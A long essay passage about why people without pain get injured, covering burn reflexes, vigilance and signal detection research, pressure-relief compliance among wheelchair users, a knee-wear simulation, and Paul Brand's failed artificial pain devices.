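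In the first test, both amputees and two of the people with ordinary arms had to open the hand themselves when they felt the tingle. There were ten trials at each of nine water temperatures between 30 and 80°C. The second test involved all six people but only two temperatures, 30 and 65°C, and the hand now had a built-in reflex. When the predicted temperature was too high, a simulated spinal neuron cut the command to the closing muscle and strengthened the command to the opening one. The participants still tried to open the hand themselves, as before.

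The median time from grasping the tube to letting go fell from 1.93 seconds without the reflex to 1.39 with it. Excluding the 0.75 seconds the software took to predict the temperature in both cases, the time fell from 1.18 seconds to 0.64, or by almost half. The participants themselves were no faster. The median time they took to press a button to show that they had felt the tingle was 0.33 seconds in the first test and 0.35 in the second. The release was faster because the reflex began opening the hand before their muscle signals changed.

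The reflex probably helped, because the hand started to open at 0.75 seconds in the second test and at 1.32 seconds in the first. But with only six people and two different set-ups, we can't tell precisely how much it helped. Two participants did only the second test and may have been quicker than the others, although Xie and colleagues found no significant differences between people. The others had already practised in the first test. The hot trials ranged from 62.5 to 80°C in the first test and were all at 65°C in the second.

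On human skin, the half-second saved would seldom matter. At 60°C, where a burn takes 3 seconds, the slower hand would still let go in time. Moritz and Henriques found that a rise from 55 to 60°C shortened the time to a burn by a factor of roughly seven to ten. If another five-degree rise had the same effect, water at 65°C would burn skin in 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, and both the faster and slower hands would let go too late. The most useful improvement would be a faster sensor. The experiment is more encouraging about painless alarms, since people who were waiting for a tingle noticed it about 94 percent of the time and acted on it. It did not show whether they would do the same while occupied with something else, such as cooking dinner.

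### Which injuries speed explains

Some injuries to people without pain surely come from contact too brief for a deliberate response. A quick touch on a hot grill could burn them more deeply than it would someone who feels pain, because their hand stays there a little longer.

Cuts are probably similar. A reflex can't undo the damage a blade does as it breaks the skin, but it can limit how deep the blade goes. The fast pain fibres that Thorell and colleagues suspect drive the early burst would be useful here, since their group first described them as carrying pain from mechanical force. A person who can't feel pain but is watching the knife can also stop, perhaps a few tenths of a second later. If the blade is moving fast, that delay could turn a nick into a severed tendon.

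Most of the burns in the previous section took longer. In the McGill heat-lamp experiment, even the observers who felt pain took many seconds to pull away, so they were not relying on a reflex that works in a tenth of a second. The student under the lamp, Miss C. on her radiator and Cameron at her stove all had far more than half a second to move, but did not know they needed to.

Case reports may exaggerate this pattern, because doctors have less reason to write up a quick burn on a fingertip, which anyone can get, than a burn from kneeling on a radiator. Even so, a reflex that is a quarter of a second faster than deliberate correction cannot explain burns that took a minute, let alone pressure sores. Nor does it explain why people fail to notice a danger they have promised themselves to watch for.

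A person who sees the danger coming doesn't need a reflex either, because they can start deciding what to do before contact. Morrison and colleagues describe neurons in monkeys that fire when heat hurts a patch of skin on the face, and also when the monkey sees something threatening approach the same patch. In people, a shock to the wrist makes the eyes blink more strongly when the hand is close to the face, and the person's expectations change the size of the blink. The nervous system can thus prepare a defence before anything touches the skin. Such defences may or may not develop normally in someone who has never been hurt by an approaching object, but anyone who can see the danger coming still has time to decide.

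James had that time, since sitting down on a car engine takes longer than a third of a second, and he could see what he was climbing onto. A working reflex might have got him off the hot metal sooner, but the lack of one does not explain why he climbed onto it.

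## Hours of watching for a rare signal

Brand told his patients to "never let up", which meant watching all day for something that hardly ever happens. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War, when British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay and searched their radar screens for German submarines. The crews were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a flight went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies study of tank crews.

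### Mackworth's clock

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes the test he published in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally it took a double step, which the watcher had to report. Shalev gives 12 double steps in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour, so between about 0.7 and 1 percent of the steps were signals.

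In a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Later experiments found it in a wide range of tasks. The decline usually ended within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Mackworth also looked for ways to keep people alert. A half-hour break restored their performance completely. Another group expected instructions by telephone while they watched. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when it came after an hour with a message to try harder. A third group had a second display, on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but they performed no better than without the warning.

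The danger-zone group was in much the same position as Brand's patients. An expert had told them when to be careful, and they missed as many signals as before. The telephone call is harder to interpret, because it both encouraged people and interrupted a monotonous hour. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the call's effect to the interruption and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect. The danger-zone result supports this, although that warning came before the watch and the call came in the middle of it.

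Mackworth could also reduce or remove the decline in detection by telling people how well they were doing. Pain gives a cook this feedback within a second of touching a hot pan, but someone who can't feel pain may not get it until that evening, when somebody finds the blister.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A watcher can miss a signal because it looks too much like everything else, or because she noticed something and decided it wasn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Sensitivity is how well she can tell signals from noise, and the criterion is how much evidence she needs before reporting one.

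Suppose a woman who cannot feel her feet checks them for the redness that comes before a wound, and gives each patch of skin a redness score. Healthy patches average 0 and damaged patches average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages in standard deviations, so here it is 2. If she acts on scores above 1, she catches 84 percent of the damaged patches and raises a false alarm over 16 percent of the healthy ones. If she waits for a score above 2, her sensitivity is the same, but she catches only 50 percent, with false alarms over 2 percent.

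Poor light could also halve her catch. If it left the two averages only 1 apart and she kept her criterion at 1, she would catch 50 percent of the damaged patches and still raise false alarms over 16 percent of the healthy ones. Researchers therefore need to count false alarms as well as misses to tell which change has occurred.

When signals are rare, even an ideal observer uses a strict criterion. Suppose 1 percent of her checks fall on damaged skin. A damaged patch is e^(2x − 2) times as likely as a healthy one to produce a score of x. But healthy patches are 99 times as common, so damage is more likely only if e^(2x − 2) is greater than 99, which means a score above about 3.3. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 checks, ten of them on damaged skin.

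| Criterion | Damaged patches caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 157 | 159 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The observer who makes the fewest mistakes misses nine wounds out of ten. This makes sense only if a missed wound and a needless look are equally bad. If a missed wound is K times as bad, the ideal observer acts when e^(2x − 2) is greater than 99/K. With K at 99, the best criterion goes back to 1, which produces 157 false alarms. Pain also produces many false alarms, but a person without pain has to keep choosing to accept them because they know that wounds are serious.

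Real watchers adjust in the same direction. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. The more often a larger disc appeared, the more readily people reported one, whether or not it was there. Klein and Feltmate also cite an analysis of 30 studies suggesting that watchers begin by expecting too many signals and gradually report fewer, to match the true rate. Someone who inspects her feet and almost always finds nothing is likely to become less ready to decide that she sees an injury, even when there is one.

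### Lapses

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether watchers lose sensitivity or only become stricter about reporting a signal. See and colleagues (1995), whose analysis Klein and Feltmate summarise, compared 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority. But watchers in many of these tasks hardly ever raise false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is close to zero, a stricter criterion can barely lower it, so only the hit rate falls noticeably. The calculated sensitivity, d′, then drops even though the watcher can see as well as before.

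One team tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For some participants, the team also included words for other animals, which might tempt them into false alarms. When the team compared only the responses to the two kinds of animal word, people had become stricter over time but were no worse at telling the words apart. Klein and Feltmate accept the point about false alarms but think it goes too far to reject every finding of lost sensitivity.

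A newer method adds attentional lapses to the calculation. Researchers vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it. An attentive person reports nearly all the strong signals. Someone whose mind is elsewhere 5 percent of the time will miss about 5 percent of even the strongest ones, so the top of the curve drops. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep, and a stricter criterion moves it sideways. At first, one group using this method found that lapses, sensitivity and criterion all changed over a watch. When others applied it to a much larger set of data, lapses better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a study from this year that again found changes in criterion and lapses but none in sensitivity.

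If that holds up, better lighting or a clearer warning label would do little for a person without pain who has stopped looking. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment with a signal more like pain. People usually keep watch better by ear than by eye, partly because they can look away from a screen. When researchers set up the display so that people couldn't avoid seeing it, they did equally well by eye and by ear. The pain of a burn is also hard to avoid noticing, but a person who can't feel it has to look for the injury, and a foot is out of sight for most of the day.

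### Why attention fades

The oldest of the current explanations is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. Parasuraman's 1979 experiments, described by Klein and Feltmate, fit this well. People listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. In the easier task, they had to notice a tone within a burst of noise. In the harder one, every sound was a tone and they had to notice when one was slightly louder, which meant remembering the normal loudness. Sensitivity fell only in the harder task at the faster rate. In another experiment, a 30-second rest every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

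Depletion does not easily explain performance on tasks that are demanding but varied. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Another explanation is that watching is so dull that the mind wanders. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025), Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues asked students to press a key for every digit shown on a screen except 3. Fifteen times in ten minutes, they paused the task to ask how far the students' attention had drifted. Among the 310 students in the analysis, accuracy fell by 6.9 percent from the first third of the task to the last, while reported mind-wandering rose by 26 percent. Students whose mind-wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation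 of −0.48.

Mind-wandering could have caused the errors, but the students may also have reported being distracted because they noticed they were doing badly. Those who said they were motivated or interested had less mind-wandering, but there was no clear difference in how fast their accuracy fell. They rated their motivation and interest after the task, when they already knew how it had gone.

A third account holds that minds wander by default, and that keeping them on a task takes executive control, the ability to keep one's thoughts and actions on a goal. On this view, the supply of attention stays constant but control weakens. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, using data from 589 people who did a 33-minute task without breaks. Participants reported which way the middle arrow in a row pointed while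 ignoring the arrows beside it, and pressed a different key if the middle arrow was out of line. Ignoring the other arrows measured control, and spotting the displaced one measured vigilance. Both got worse over the session, but the two declines were only weakly related, and the measure of change in control was unreliable. Two earlier studies also went against the theory. In one, people whose control had been worn down beforehand kept watch as well as anyone else.

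The fourth account, opportunity cost, treats the decline as a decision. A person watching a clock cannot give that attention to anything else, and as time passes with no signal, the alternatives look better. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, explain that people may weigh the alternatives without being aware of it. The theory predicts that a person doing two things at once will get worse at one while improving at the other. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people in two experiments detect targets while steering in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes. Performance declined at different times on different measures, and the pattern depended on how fast the targets came. Rann and Almor think that overload, boredom and opportunity cost all played a part, so their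 study only mildly supports the theory.

Mackworth's telephone call is better evidence for opportunity cost. If the watchers had run out of attention after an hour, a message should not have restored it. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a study in which rewards improved performance, though only briefly.

In the latest reviews, Klein and Feltmate think each explanation is partly true and that several usually operate together, in proportions that depend on the situation. Lupiáñez and colleagues, writing in September 2026, expect more progress from modeling how these causes interact than from searching for the dominant one. That seems right for the laboratory, but it makes Brand's patients harder to interpret. If people weigh whether attention is worthwhile without knowing it, a man who decides to skip a check and a man whose mind drifts past it may both miss it for the same reason.

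### Checking once a minute

A person who cannot feel pain and checks her body once a minute for 16 waking hours makes 960 checks a day. If she misses 1 percent, she misses about 10 a day, or 3,500 a year. If she misses 10 percent, which is about the size of the drop Mackworth found after half an hour, she misses 96 a day.

Most of these misses do no harm, because nothing is wrong at the time. If they happen at random, the next check will usually catch what the last one missed. At a miss rate of 1 percent, she would miss two particular checks in a row only once in 10,000 times. But people tend to be distracted for minutes at a time. Someone absorbed in a film might miss ten checks in a row and go eleven minutes without one, and water at 49°C burns skin in nine minutes.

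Some dangers can also injure her between checks a minute apart, even if she never misses a check. The table uses the hot-water burn times from the previous section and ignores the time she needs to react.

| Water temperature | Time to a burn | Chance that a check falls in time | Checks needed each day to be sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49°C | 9 minutes | Certain | about 107 |
| 55°C | 20 seconds | 33 percent | 2,880 |
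| 60°C | 3 seconds | 5 percent | 19,200 |

Checking takes time too. If it takes five seconds to look at her hands, glance at her feet and shift her weight, then 960 checks take 80 minutes a day, and 19,200 checks would take almost 27 hours. Even with 960 checks, the sensitivity of 2 and criterion of 1 from the earlier example would give her about 150 false alarms a day. If each took a minute to investigate, they would add two and a half hours.

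Besides taking time, each check interrupts what she is doing, so she could never read, talk or work for a full minute without a break. Even being ready for an interruption can make people perform worse. Mackworth's watchers did worse simply because they were expecting the telephone to ring. Watching her body and doing her job presumably each make her worse at the other.

It may be reasonable for her to skip checks. Suppose a wound takes up 40 hours of her time in dressings, appointments and rest, which is 144,000 seconds. A five-second check is worth making if it has at least a one in 28,800 chance of preventing a wound. At 960 checks a day, that means preventing one wound every 30 days. If her checks prevent fewer than that, she spends more time checking than the checks save. This calculation leaves out infection and amputation, which should count for much more than 40 hours. But those are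 rare, they come later, and nothing hurts in the meantime, so someone could easily leave them out too.

### How far the laboratory applies

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and the volunteers were often students with nothing at stake. The psychologist Peter Hancock, whose argument Hemmerich and colleagues discuss, suspects that researchers create the vigilance decrement by making people keep a watch they would never choose. People sometimes perform better when the stakes are real. In a study of people reading mammograms, sensitivity to signs of cancer did not decline.

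But the radar crews had far more at stake than the students and still missed submarines. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite realistic studies of automated driving, in which drivers became worse at detecting critical events. A person without pain is more like the drivers than the students, because her own body is at risk. James had as much reason to be careful as anyone, but it didn't keep him off the engine.

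The clock's signal also disappeared within a second, whereas a red mark on the heel can last until the next inspection. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent, reviewing the evidence in 1971, found no decline in detection for signals that stay in view. The laboratory results are therefore a better guide to burns, where there is little time to act, than to sores, which take hours to form. Unlike the clock watchers, a person without pain also knows that danger is more likely at some times than others. She can watch closely in the kitchen and relax on the sofa, if there is nothing sharp on it.

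### Habits and if-then plans

The best reply to the arithmetic is that nobody needs to check every minute. An if-then plan, such as "if I pick up a cup, I will test it first", ties an action to a cue. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions. With enough repetition, the action becomes a habit that the person no longer has to remember. If she has 30 such cues a day and misses 1 percent, she misses one check roughly every three days. At five seconds each, the checks take two and a half minutes a day instead of 80.

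Vigilance research gives some reason to think that practising a safety check until it is automatic would work. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider (1981), who trained people over several hundred trials until they could detect a target with little effort. Their performance held up for the whole session, and declined only in tasks that still needed deliberate attention. If it took 500 repetitions to make testing a cup automatic, someone who drinks five cups of tea a day would need 100 days.

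Pedro's test of each cup and the McGill student's search for shell cuts were routines of this sort. The cue came before the harm, or soon enough after it to prevent an infection, and neither person had to keep watch between cues.

But a plan only works for dangers somebody has thought of. James would have needed one for car engines. A plan also needs a cue that the person will notice, and resting a hand on a radiator during a conversation may not provide one. Fisk and Schneider's volunteers practised on targets the experimenters had chosen, whereas the things that can injure a foot don't all look alike.

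The habit of checking may also fade if the checks never find anything, just as watchers report signals less readily when signals are rare. Training may help, since *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. A parent could copy that training by hiding a pebble in a child's shoe every few days, so the child has a reason to keep looking.

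## Standing, sitting and walking: damage that builds up slowly

A plan such as "if I pick up a cup, I will test it first" works because reaching for the cup is a cue to test it. Sitting in a chair has no such cue. The harm builds up over an hour or more, and no single minute seems dangerous. People who can feel their bodies prevent this harm many times a day without noticing, because mild discomfort makes them move.

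### Fidgeting and limping

In *Analysis of healthy sitting behavior*, Reenalda, Van Geffen and colleagues (2009) sat 25 non-disabled men in a wheelchair to watch a film for an hour, and told them only to sit comfortably and naturally. A mat on the seat recorded the pressure under the sitting bones, the two points of the pelvis that press hardest on the seat. A probe taped to the skin measured oxygen in the tissue. In 19 of the men, oxygen fell slowly while they sat still, because their weight squeezed the blood vessels, and rose quickly when they shifted. These men shifted 7.8 times an hour on average, or about every eight minutes.

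They were paying attention to the film, so they probably didn't decide to make most of these movements. *In-chair Movements of Healthy People during Prolonged Sitting* says that people make such small movements in search of comfort, and that the movements prevent sores. Reenalda and colleagues did not ask the men whether they felt uncomfortable, so the link to discomfort is an inference. It fits the fact that three other men hardly moved and their oxygen stayed steady, as one would expect if people move when the tissue needs it.

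According to *Investigating the Impact of Pressure Relief Performance*, prolonged pressure on the buttocks after a spinal cord injury no longer triggers the feedback that makes other people move. Many people with these injuries also have trouble moving, so paralysis as well as lost feeling may contribute to their sores.

A limp protects an injured joint by taking weight off it. Tanya, who never limped, twisted the same ankle again and again until, by her mother's account, the joint was permanently damaged. Doctors call this kind of breakdown Charcot arthropathy. It happens when a person who can't feel an injured joint keeps putting weight on it.

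Brand and Yancey describe an extreme case at a leprosy hospital in New Guinea. When a bell called the patients together, a young man on crutches fell behind the others. He tucked the crutches under his arm and ran on both feet, although one ankle was already dislocated. The end of his shin bone broke through the skin, and small stones and twigs lodged in the marrow. Brand had to amputate the leg below the knee. The man was proud of how fast he had run. He had a bandage and crutches to remind him of the injury, so he lacked urgency more than information.

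Brand also found that ordinary walking could injure his patients, because they took every step in the same way. People with healthy feet change their stride over a long walk as one part of the foot gets sore, and this spreads the load. Someone who takes 6,000 steps a day puts each foot down 3,000 times. If every step lands the same way, the same patch of skin bears the most pressure each time. Each step is harmless by itself, so the person has no dangerous act to avoid and no obvious moment to stop.

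### A rule every thirty minutes

Rehabilitation centres teach wheelchair users to replace the missing signal with a rule to lean or lift themselves off the seat at fixed intervals. UHN's patient handout *Pressure Relief Techniques* recommends one to two minutes of relief every 15 minutes, while under other guidelines, 15 seconds once an hour is enough.

Sprigle, Sonenblum and Feng (2019), in *Pressure redistributing in-seat movement activities by persons with spinal cord injury*, measured how well people follow the rule. They recruited 17 adults in their first year after rehabilitation, from two centres that taught patients to relieve pressure at least every 30 minutes. Four force sensors under each person's cushion took a reading every second during at least two periods of about two weeks, several months apart.

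At the start, each person leaned and reached on a pressure mat so the researchers could match that person's movements to the sensor readings. They counted a pressure relief when the load on the seat fell by 90 percent for 15 seconds to two minutes. They counted a weight shift when the load under either sitting bone fell by at least 30 percent for 15 seconds, so every relief was also a weight shift.

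| Period | People | Reliefs per hour | Weight shifts per hour | Longest gap between weight shifts, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.52 | 3.3 | 106 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.51 | 2.8 | 132 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.36 | 2.4 | 147 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 191 |

The rule required two reliefs an hour, but in the first period people did about one every two hours, which is four in an eight-hour day in the chair instead of 16. Individuals' figures rose and fell without a consistent trend, and the later rows of the table cover fewer people, so the apparent decline may not mean that people got worse. Sprigle and colleagues concluded that the reliefs had not become a routine.

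They also asked participants how often they relieved pressure, and 34 of the 47 answers were too high. The answers were closer to the number of weight shifts, so people may have been counting every lean and reach. But 14 of the 17 participants admitted at least once to relieving pressure less often than every 30 minutes, so many of them knew they weren't doing it often enough.

The study was small. Nine of the participants still had some feeling in their buttocks, so they had a weak signal as well as the rule, which makes the low numbers more striking.

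Reminders can get wheelchair users to do many more of their pressure reliefs. Hubli, Zemp and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback improves compliance of pressure relief activities in wheelchair users*, put pressure mats under the cushions of nine people for three weeks. In the first week, the median participant did 11 percent of the reliefs that a therapist had set. In the second week, a phone prompted them whenever a relief was overdue, and the figure rose to 82 percent. When the researchers took the phones back for the third week, it fell to 20 percent.

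The phone tracked whether people had moved but gave them no information about the state of their tissue. A simple reminder was therefore enough to produce most of the missing movements, as the attentional-lapse explanation predicts. The explanation also predicts that reminders would prevent most injuries, but Hubli and colleagues did not measure sores. The study had only nine participants, and some of the team declared a conflict of interest.

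Getting a sore doesn't seem to teach people much either. *Reviewing the Literature on the Effectiveness of Pressure Relieving Movements* describes two surveys. In one, people who had recently had a sore reported slightly more precautions than those who had not, with median scores of 48 and 45. In the other, having had a sore made no significant difference to how often people relieved pressure. Hubli and colleagues cite a study in which more than 80 percent of people who had already had a sore did not believe they were at risk of another. Based on the learning rule described earlier, one reason may be that the sore appears long after the sitting that caused it and doesn't hurt.

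### Bob Gross's ankle

Wheelchair users felt ordinary pain for years before their injuries, but that experience does not seem to keep them shifting position. The basketball player Bob Gross lost the pain signal for only a few hours.

Sports Illustrated's *Off on a Wronged Foot* (1978) describes what happened. In early March 1978 the left ankle of Gross, a forward for the Portland Trail Blazers, began to hurt. The team doctor, Robert Cook, diagnosed tendinitis and did not take an X-ray. By 18 March the pain was so bad that Gross needed an injection of the anaesthetic Xylocaine to play. Three nights later he needed three injections. On 23 March, in Milwaukee, one of Cook's associates switched to a longer-lasting anaesthetic and tried three times before finding the right spot. Gross played, and the ankle broke. "I didn't feel anything when the bone fractured," he said. "I only heard the noise."

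Willamette Week's *Why Bill Walton Wanted Out* (1978) reports that the injections on the night of the break came at three points in the game, but agrees that nobody had taken an X-ray.

Gross had learned all his life to protect sore ankles, and he knew this one was injured, but that knowledge did not help him once the ankle was numb. He did not know how bad the injury was, though. He told Sports Illustrated that the doctors had called it tendinitis, and that an ankle with tendinitis can safely take any amount of anaesthetic. His coach, Jack Ramsay, said that professional players know the risks and should ask if they don't.

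In terms of Mahajan and colleagues' model, Gross's doctors had given him a low value of *b* for a serious injury. His pain was getting worse from game to game, which was good evidence that they were wrong, but the injections took that evidence away. The bone might have broken even without them. But by then he needed an injection to play at all, so without one the pain would probably have kept him off the court. He missed the rest of the season and, according to StatMuse, played 53 games in the next one.

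His teammate Bill Walton knew what had happened to Gross, and took an injection before a playoff game four weeks later. It barely helped, and he played 15 minutes on a foot that hurt. Earlier X-rays had shown nothing, but one taken the next day showed a broken bone. Cook said that the break was unrelated to the pain Walton had been having and that the injection had not numbed the area. People can evidently play through pain when enough is at stake, so feeling pain does not guarantee that they will stop.

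### Two thousand simulated knees

The cases of Gross and the wheelchair users can't show how much a signal helps compared with a good rule, because nobody can test the same body under both conditions. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, made this comparison in a simulation of floor layers, whose work is hard on the knees.

Each simulated worker starts at 16 and can work until 65. Every year he divides his time among eight types of working day, and the best-paid type wears the knee. The condition of the knee, M, changes by

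M next year = M this year − d/κ,

where d is the wear from the work he chose, given the state the knee is already in, and κ is how well that particular knee resists wear. Maass drew a different κ for each of 2,000 workers, and no worker can observe his own. The career ends when the knee no longer allows any mix of work that yields half of a healthy worker's output.

Some of the workers have a signal that gets stronger with the load on the knee and with existing wear. Each year they choose the best-paid mix of work whose total felt load stays under a ceiling of 0.38. They know the felt load only for work they have done, and treat all other work as painless.

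Memory matters a great deal, and a simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a worker picks one kind of work for a whole year. Kneeling work pays 10 with a felt load of 0.8, mixed work pays 8 with a load of 0.5, and light work pays 6 with a load of 0.2. The worker has to find out that only light work is under the ceiling.

| Year | Worker who remembers every job | Worker who remembers only last year |
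|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kneeling, too painful | Kneeling, too painful |
| 2 | Mixed, too painful | Mixed, too painful |
| 3 | Light, and stays there | Kneeling again |
| 4 | Light | Mixed again |

The second worker never reaches the light work, because by the time mixed work hurts he has forgotten that kneeling hurt more. In Maass's full simulation, workers without lasting memory went back to the heavy work an average of 6.6 times in a career, while workers with it never did.

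| Simulated worker | Age when work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels the load, remembers only last year | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels the load and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day, no signal | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Feeling and remembering added 4.4 years on average compared with working at full effort. About 69 percent of the workers gained years and none lost any, but 23 percent ended up with less output.

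The last row matters most for people without pain. Maass does not accept it as a fair baseline, because a new floor layer would not know which work is gentlest. But a person without pain who has had good advice does know this. In the model, that person works almost two years longer than someone with a working signal but produces 1.7 fewer units of output, presumably because strong knees get the same protection as weak ones. Knowledge can therefore mostly replace pain here, as long as the rule names the right work and the worker always follows it. The simulated workers always follow the rule, whereas the wheelchair users did about a quarter of their reliefs.

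Maass also works out when a signal is worth having. The individual must be unable to predict the danger in advance, avoiding the danger must be easy, and ignoring it must do serious harm. He tested the first condition with a simulated rover whose wear depended only on its load. Caution alone added 181 months to the rover's service life, and the signal added only about 15 more. In the floor-layer model, the signal no longer helped once kneeling time was capped.

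This is one author's model, and no real floor layers took part. Maass based the rate of wear on published measurements of cartilage loss, but he chose how much κ varies between people. Over the range he tried, the signal added 3.1 to 5.6 years. It added only 0.65 years, and slightly reduced output, when he first trained the simulated workers on a whole population of knees so that they already had a sensible schedule.

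### What the rule leaves out

In the simulation, a worker can learn his own κ only by wearing out the knee that the knowledge was meant to protect. Wheelchair users have much the same problem, because how long they can safely sit depends on the person, the cushion and the state of the tissue that day, and a fixed interval doesn't account for any of these. In its strongest form, the missing-information explanation is that a person may remember the rule, take it seriously and follow it exactly, and still be hurt because the rule was wrong for that body on that day.

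The National Pressure Injury Advisory Panel's *Pressure Injuries in Seated Individuals* (2025), part of the international guideline, states that no comparative study has established how often seated people should move. Tissue can begin to run short of blood after as little as ten minutes of sitting, even on a good cushion. The panel advises tailoring the interval between movements to the individual.

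How long each pressure relief should last is also uncertain. *Reviewing the Literature* describes a study of 46 people with spinal cord injuries who needed an average of 1 minute 51 seconds off the seat before their tissue oxygen recovered. The quickest needed 42 seconds. Many guidelines recommend between 15 seconds and a minute, so an average patient could start every relief on time but end it too early.

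Inspecting the skin doesn't replace pain either. Reenalda and colleagues explain that deep sores start in the muscle under the sitting bones, where the pressure is higher than at the skin. Someone who checks their skin every evening will find these sores late.

People who cannot feel pain also have to move more often, because they can't tell how long they can safely sit on a given day. Suppose that time averages 60 minutes, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes from day to day. Moving every 30 minutes would not be often enough on about 7 percent of days. Moving every 20 minutes would cut that to about 2 percent, but would require 24 moves in an eight-hour day. A person who could feel the limit approaching would need only about eight. Without that signal, the person has to treat every day as one of the worst, which gives them more moves to forget and more reason to skip them.

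One comparison suggests that the movements wheelchair users are taught may matter less than ordinary fidgeting. Sonenblum and Sprigle (2018), in *Some people move it, move it… for pressure injury prevention*, studied 29 wheelchair users, 12 of whom had had repeated sores. Hubli and colleagues report that people without a history of sores made significantly more weight shifts, but the two groups did not differ in deliberate pressure reliefs, which both did less than once every three hours. The study can't show whether moving less led to the sores, because repeated sores may also make a person move less. But it fits the idea that many small movements, made for other reasons, provide some of the protection that discomfort provides for everyone else.

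Better information would not be enough for everyone. Hubli's participants would do most of the pressure reliefs they missed if a phone prompted them, and the man in New Guinea could hardly have overlooked his injury. Lapses account for most of the reliefs that people skip, while missing information accounts for the harm that would remain if they skipped none. Researchers could test the second explanation by timing prompts according to measured load instead of the clock. *A pressure monitoring approach for pressure ulcer prevention* proposes a monitor that adds up pressure over time, subtracts recovery, and prompts the user to relieve pressure only when the total gets too high, which may be more or less often than a fixed schedule would.

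## An alarm that did not hurt: Paul Brand's artificial pain project

More than fifty years ago, Paul Brand tried to build a pressure monitor for patients who had lost feeling to leprosy or diabetes, or had never had it. He called his grant application "A Practical Substitute for Pain". According to Brand and Yancey, the US National Institutes of Health had received many proposals for reducing pain but never one for creating it, and agreed to fund the project. Brand argued that spending a million dollars to warn people of the worst dangers might save many millions in treatment and amputations. His team hoped to keep the useful part of pain without the hurt. One engineer joked that healthy people would soon want to replace their own pain with a signal in a hearing aid.

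### Hums, buzzes and lights

Engineers at Louisiana State University made the sensors, which were metal discs smaller than a shirt button. Pressure changed a disc's electrical resistance and set off a current. Brand's team then had to decide how much pressure, or heat, should trigger an alarm. The alarm had to go off when a patient gripped a piece of broken glass, but not when they gripped a fork or jumped over a puddle.

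Living tissue also changes its pain threshold. An inflamed finger becomes about ten times as sensitive to pain, which discourages people from using it, while a metal disc always responds to the same pressure. The team also had to allow for the repeated loads of ordinary walking and for steady pressure, which could injure a pig's skin at only one pound per square inch. Each sensor would have needed its own computer chip to track all this, so the team settled for fixed thresholds.

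The team gave volunteers gloves and socks with the sensors built in. Metal fatigue and corrosion ruined many sensors after a few hundred uses, and a set lasted a week or two. Each sensor cost about $450, so a patient could wear out a $2,000 sock on one long walk around the hospital grounds. Short circuits caused false alarms. The patients soon worried more about protecting the sensors than about protecting themselves.

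The first alarm was a device like a hearing aid. It hummed under normal pressure, buzzed at slight danger and made a piercing noise at serious danger. When a patient with a damaged hand turned a screwdriver too hard and set off the piercing noise, he assumed the glove was wrong again and kept turning. Flashing lights failed in the same way, and some patients got bored with the signals.

### A shock in the armpit

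Professor Tims, one of the Louisiana engineers, told Brand that the team would never protect these limbs unless the signal really hurt. One of his students built a battery-powered coil that gave a harmless but painful electric shock. The patients could not have felt it on their hands, so the team taped it to their armpits, which leprosy usually spares because its bacteria grow best in cool tissue.

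Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed tended to resent the shocks as punishment for breaking rules, and did not treat them as information about their hands.

One day Brand watched Charles, one of the most conscientious volunteers, replace a gasket on a motorcycle engine. Charles put some force behind a wrench to loosen a rusted bolt, then jerked back, presumably because the coil had shocked him. He studied the bolt for a moment, reached under his shirt and disconnected a wire. Then he forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire.

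Brand gave up in about 1972, after five years, thousands of hours of work and more than a million dollars. "Any system that allowed our patients freedom of choice was doomed," he wrote. He thought pain works because it is unpleasant and the person cannot turn it off.

Brand also argued that people who have never felt pain are task-oriented. They may know from a signal that they are harming themselves, but will carry on if they want to finish the job. He considered people with a working pain system self-oriented, because they will stop however much they want to continue. Deep down, he thought, they care more about preserving themselves.

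### Other reasons to ignore an alarm

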